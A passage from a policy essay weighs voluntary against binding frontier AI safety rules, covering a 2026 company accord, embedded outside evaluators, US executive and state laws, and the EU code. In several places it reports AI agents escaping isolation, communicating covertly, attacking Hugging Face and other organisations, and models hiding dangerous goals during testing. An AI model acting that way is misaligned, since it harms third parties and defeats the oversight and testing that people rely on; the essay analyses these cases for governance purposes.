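The accord improves on the governance measures most companies had written down. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of twelve frameworks had nothing on internal audit, and the accord includes both internal and external checks. It also covers training, whereas the 2023 commitments concentrated on safety before public release.

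The weak point is the phrase "operating as intended", because the company decides what is intended. Alder and Birch could both pass such an audit despite their very different risk tolerances, just as both could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Under the accord, the reports go to a committee of the company's board. If they go no further, outsiders will be no better able to judge the results than they were in 2023.

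The accord originally had no dates. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force adopted its charter in October. The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed some dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then, according to the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

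These dates make part of the accord easy to check, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. They also mean that somebody in government is following up, which was missing in 2023. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also a little odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit.

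Nobody has announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open making the four steps law later. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, and said an audit would not prevent incidents like the recent ones. But he thought companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing.

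In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Robin Jia, also at the university, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing and expected hacking incidents to have worse consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a positive step in many ways, but noted that it left questions unanswered.

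The signatories themselves were not especially enthusiastic about the accord. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who reportedly drafted it, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called it a start. Elon Musk said the executives had essentially agreed to grade one another's homework. The accord actually has each company choose its own outside auditor, though that arrangement has problems too.

Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies had taken or promised several of the accord's steps before they signed it, which makes it hard to credit the accord with those steps. They also report that OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was pacing its progress and sometimes chose not to train a model. This is the best kind of evidence for self-regulation, because a company gave up something valuable without an order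 from a regulator. But it is a single case, two months after a very public failure, and doesn't show what OpenAI would do when fewer people were watching.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI went further that autumn and let outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

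OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Arrangements like these could solve the main problem with the study of the 2023 commitments. An assessor with enough access could confirm, without publishing details useful to a thief, that a company protects its weights. It could also find things the company would not have volunteered. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other.

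How much the public learns will depend on the terms of the agreement. If it leaves out a company's internal security, a favourable report is no evidence that the security is good. Delaying a report matters most when the company is about to release the model it covers, because the warning could arrive after the release. Redactions are easier to defend, but readers can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or something embarrassing.

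Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. In the United States, banks can't refuse to admit those examiners, who work for regulators with the power to order a bank to change its practices. METR's staff are at Anthropic at the company's invitation. If they found that Anthropic was about to release a model in breach of its own policy, they could report it but would have no legal power to stop the release.

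## Whether the standards should be made binding

Since January 2026, California has been able to seek a fine if Anthropic breaks its own safety policy. The policy is only partly voluntary, because Anthropic decides what goes into it but must then follow it. Other governments leave companies different amounts of choice.

### From voluntary review to legal duties

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is close to the voluntary end of the range. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to design "a voluntary framework with AI developers" for reviewing unreleased models. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides using classified tests of hacking ability. If it is, the developer can give the government access for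 up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order sets no standard for the model to meet and doesn't mention the NIST AI RMF. It also bars reading the section on this framework as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework in August but still had not published it on 13 October. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had previewed it to selected companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations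 asked the White House to release it.

The review may also be less voluntary than it looks. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them from public access. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such requests as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the political right. A formal licensing system would need a basis in statute, as Just Security points out, and the order doesn't claim to have one.

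Texas law gives companies a legal reason to follow NIST's guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans certain intentional abuses, such as developing an AI system to encourage suicide or crime. Its safe harbour protects a company from liability for a violation that it finds through its own internal review if it "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Because the Act refers to the "most recent version", NIST could change what the safe harbour requires by editing its Profile, without a vote in the Texas legislature.

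The safe harbour does little about severe frontier risks. A developer that accidentally loses control of its model probably hasn't broken the Texas act, so it doesn't need the defence. The safe harbour gives companies a reason to follow a standard only where they would otherwise face liability.

Colorado's original AI Act, which covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, similarly let companies base a defence on compliance with "the latest version" of the AI RMF. Dhiman notes that ISO/IEC 42001 could serve the same purpose. According to Simpson in *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI sued in April 2026 to block the act. Colorado repealed and replaced it the same year, so the defence never protected any company.

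California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers directly. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they approach incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The AI RMF would fit that description, but a company only has to explain its approach to such standards, not adopt any particular one.

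Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that the Attorney General enforces the penalties and that companies must report critical safety incidents to the state. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which gives outsiders the record of changes they previously lacked. But $1 million is only 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for a larger company. SB 53 also sets no limit on risk. Alder could publish its tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and still comply, though it would then have to stick to that figure or publicly change it.

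The EU imposes legal duties and uses a voluntary code to help companies meet them. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Until the EU publishes a formal standard, developers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance. Those that don't rely on a code must show the European Commission another adequate way of complying. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not these duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

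The Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories to the safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write the criteria themselves, as they would under NIST's framework, but the Commission can question those criteria. Alder would have to defend its risk tolerance to a regulator that can fine it.

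The UK chose a more voluntary approach. A 2023 white paper gave existing regulators a set of principles instead of a new AI law, and the government's AI Security Institute has relied on developers to let it test their models before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, has criticised this dependence on companies' goodwill and called for statutory powers.

### How voluntary guidance becomes a legal benchmark

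A voluntary standard can acquire some legal force even without a statute like SB 53. In *Soft Law 2.0* (2023), the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez argued that soft law works better when others enforce it indirectly, for instance through insurance or funding conditions. Government purchasing can also enforce a standard indirectly. Dhiman reports that US agencies increasingly treat the AI RMF as an expected baseline when they buy AI systems, so a company that ignores it could lose a contract.

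In negligence cases, courts can also use a standard as evidence of whether a company took reasonable care. But following common practice is not always enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but a US appeals court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could likewise decide that following the AI RMF was not enough for a frontier developer, especially if the developer had skipped a cheap test that the Berkeley Profile recommends.

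Public promises create another route to making standards binding. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, as the California Attorney General's Office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how carefully it controlled its tests. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The allegations are unproven, but if the state wins, companies will have more reason to keep their safety promises, including those that no AI law required, and also a reason to promise less.

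Some supporters of soft law see it as a step toward legislation. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) praises voluntary frameworks for being quick to write and easy to adopt, but argues that they were never meant to be permanent. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that although Executive Order 14409 rejects licensing, it creates a government test for dangerous capabilities, which a mandatory system would need.

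### The case for flexible guidance

One argument for flexibility is that AI changes faster than legislators can write good rules. Anthropic used this argument in 2024 against parts of SB 1047, an earlier California bill. It wanted companies to have room to experiment, and warned that state agencies could be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

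Tests go out of date, which is a good reason not to write particular ones into a statute. It is a weaker reason to rely on voluntary guidance, which goes out of date too. The AI RMF's text has not changed since January 2023, nearly four years and several generations of models ago. SB 53 partly avoids the problem because companies can update their frameworks while remaining bound by the current version. Anthropic endorsed that bill in 2025.

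Developers also have expertise that governments lack. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, accepts this. It describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. That evidence can inform later rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

A developer's expertise doesn't entitle it to decide how much danger other people should face. OpenAI's expertise also didn't prevent the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and notes that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. Verification would be useful even if regulators knew much less about AI than the company, because many failures of this kind are visible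 in logs and internal messages.

Companies also argue that rigid or conflicting rules would slow innovation. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would spare developers a patchwork of state laws. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, called the Code's burden disproportionate and said it would put signatories at a disadvantage to companies that hadn't signed. After Executive Order 14409, the lobbying firm BGR called a voluntary framework "a workable starting point" (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

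Developers would waste a lot of effort if fifty states each required a different safety test, but a single national rule would solve that problem. Without one, states want to keep their power to regulate AI. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) describes a letter in which 36 state attorneys general opposed a federal provision to override state AI laws. CCIA Europe's complaint that signatories are at a disadvantage is an objection to voluntary codes, since a rule that bound every developer would remove the disadvantage.

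Having no formal rules can also hurt companies. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case government interventions that left the industry with major uncertainty. Developers can plan for a published test more easily than for interventions like these. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, has a more serious worry about mandatory approval. A government that can withhold a company's revenue by blocking a release could demand concessions unrelated to safety, including restrictions on speech. Independent courts would reduce that danger, and the Center for American Progress wants judicial review and mandatory disclosure of any decision to restrict a model. SB 53 avoids most of the danger by not requiring approval.

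Americans seem willing to accept some delay in AI development in exchange for rules. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project asked 3,128 US adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question didn't mention frontier models or any specific rule, so the result is evidence of a general preference and has no bearing on whether binding standards would work.

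### The case for binding rules

The main argument for binding rules is that competition rewards companies for cutting corners. If one company spends three months fixing a security problem and a competitor releases a similar model with the same flaw, the competitor may take its customers. Even executives who would prefer to be careful have to worry about this. A binding rule would let the first company take the three months knowing that its competitor had to do the same. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) called self-regulation an important first step but argued that governments would have to help create standards and make companies comply. The Berkeley researchers also want mandatory standards.

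A binding standard restrains only the competitors it covers. A US law might leave a Chinese developer free to release the same capability sooner, particularly if the developer published the weights. This limits what national rules can achieve, though it matters less for dangers that arise while a company is testing its own models. The Hugging Face attack, for example, would have been just as harmful if a Chinese company had been ahead.

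Many of those at risk are neither customers nor shareholders of the developer. In November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and two other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents affecting organisations that had not agreed to take part in a company's experiment. AI agents allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

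A company has too little reason to prevent harm that other people pay for. Suppose delaying a model's release by three months would cost an AI developer $200 million and reduce the chance of a $5 billion cyber attack from 10% to 2%. The delay would prevent $400 million of expected damage, twice what it costs. But if the victims bear all the damage, the developer gains nothing by waiting. A $1 million fine would barely change that, whereas liability for the full damage would make the delay worthwhile for the developer, provided that victims could prove their case and the developer could afford to pay.

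Companies can also withdraw promises that nobody can enforce, and several have weakened their safety policies. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said after the 2026 incidents that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". He called for mandatory incident reporting, with the power to investigate serious cases. SB 53 only partly solves the problem of withdrawn promises. Alder can't ignore its framework the night before a release, but it can weaken the framework in advance and publish a justification. To prevent that, a law would need to set a minimum standard that companies can't rewrite.

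### What a regulator could enforce

Writing that minimum standard is difficult, partly because the available tests are poor. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, explain that most tests examine only what a model does. A model that hides a dangerous goal during testing can produce the same results as a model without one. If a law treated a good result as proof of safety, companies might stop looking for problems once their models passed. They propose that legal texts limit how much weight such tests carry and that evaluators get access to evidence from inside the model. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model has a particular capability.

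A law could require developers to test their models for hacking skills without treating a clean result as permission to release. It could also require precautions that don't depend on a test score, such as isolating agents during experiments and protecting model weights. The objection that the tests are poor has little force against such duties.

Vagueness is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to make the AI RMF itself compulsory. If a regulator accused Alder of breaching Map 1.5, on risk tolerance, Alder could defeat the claim by producing one sentence that put a number on its tolerance. Many of the other subcategories would be just as easy to satisfy on paper, so making the framework compulsory might mainly produce more paperwork.

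Companies' own frameworks can be hard to enforce for the same reason. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards for any model with high hacking ability, while OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. A company that writes its own rules can benefit from their ambiguities, and SB 53 gives it a financial reason to leave some in.

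Incident reporting is easier to enforce, but legislators still have to decide which incidents developers must report. SB 53 generally counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate clause covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report only those incidents that caused death or bodily injury or met another part of the definition.
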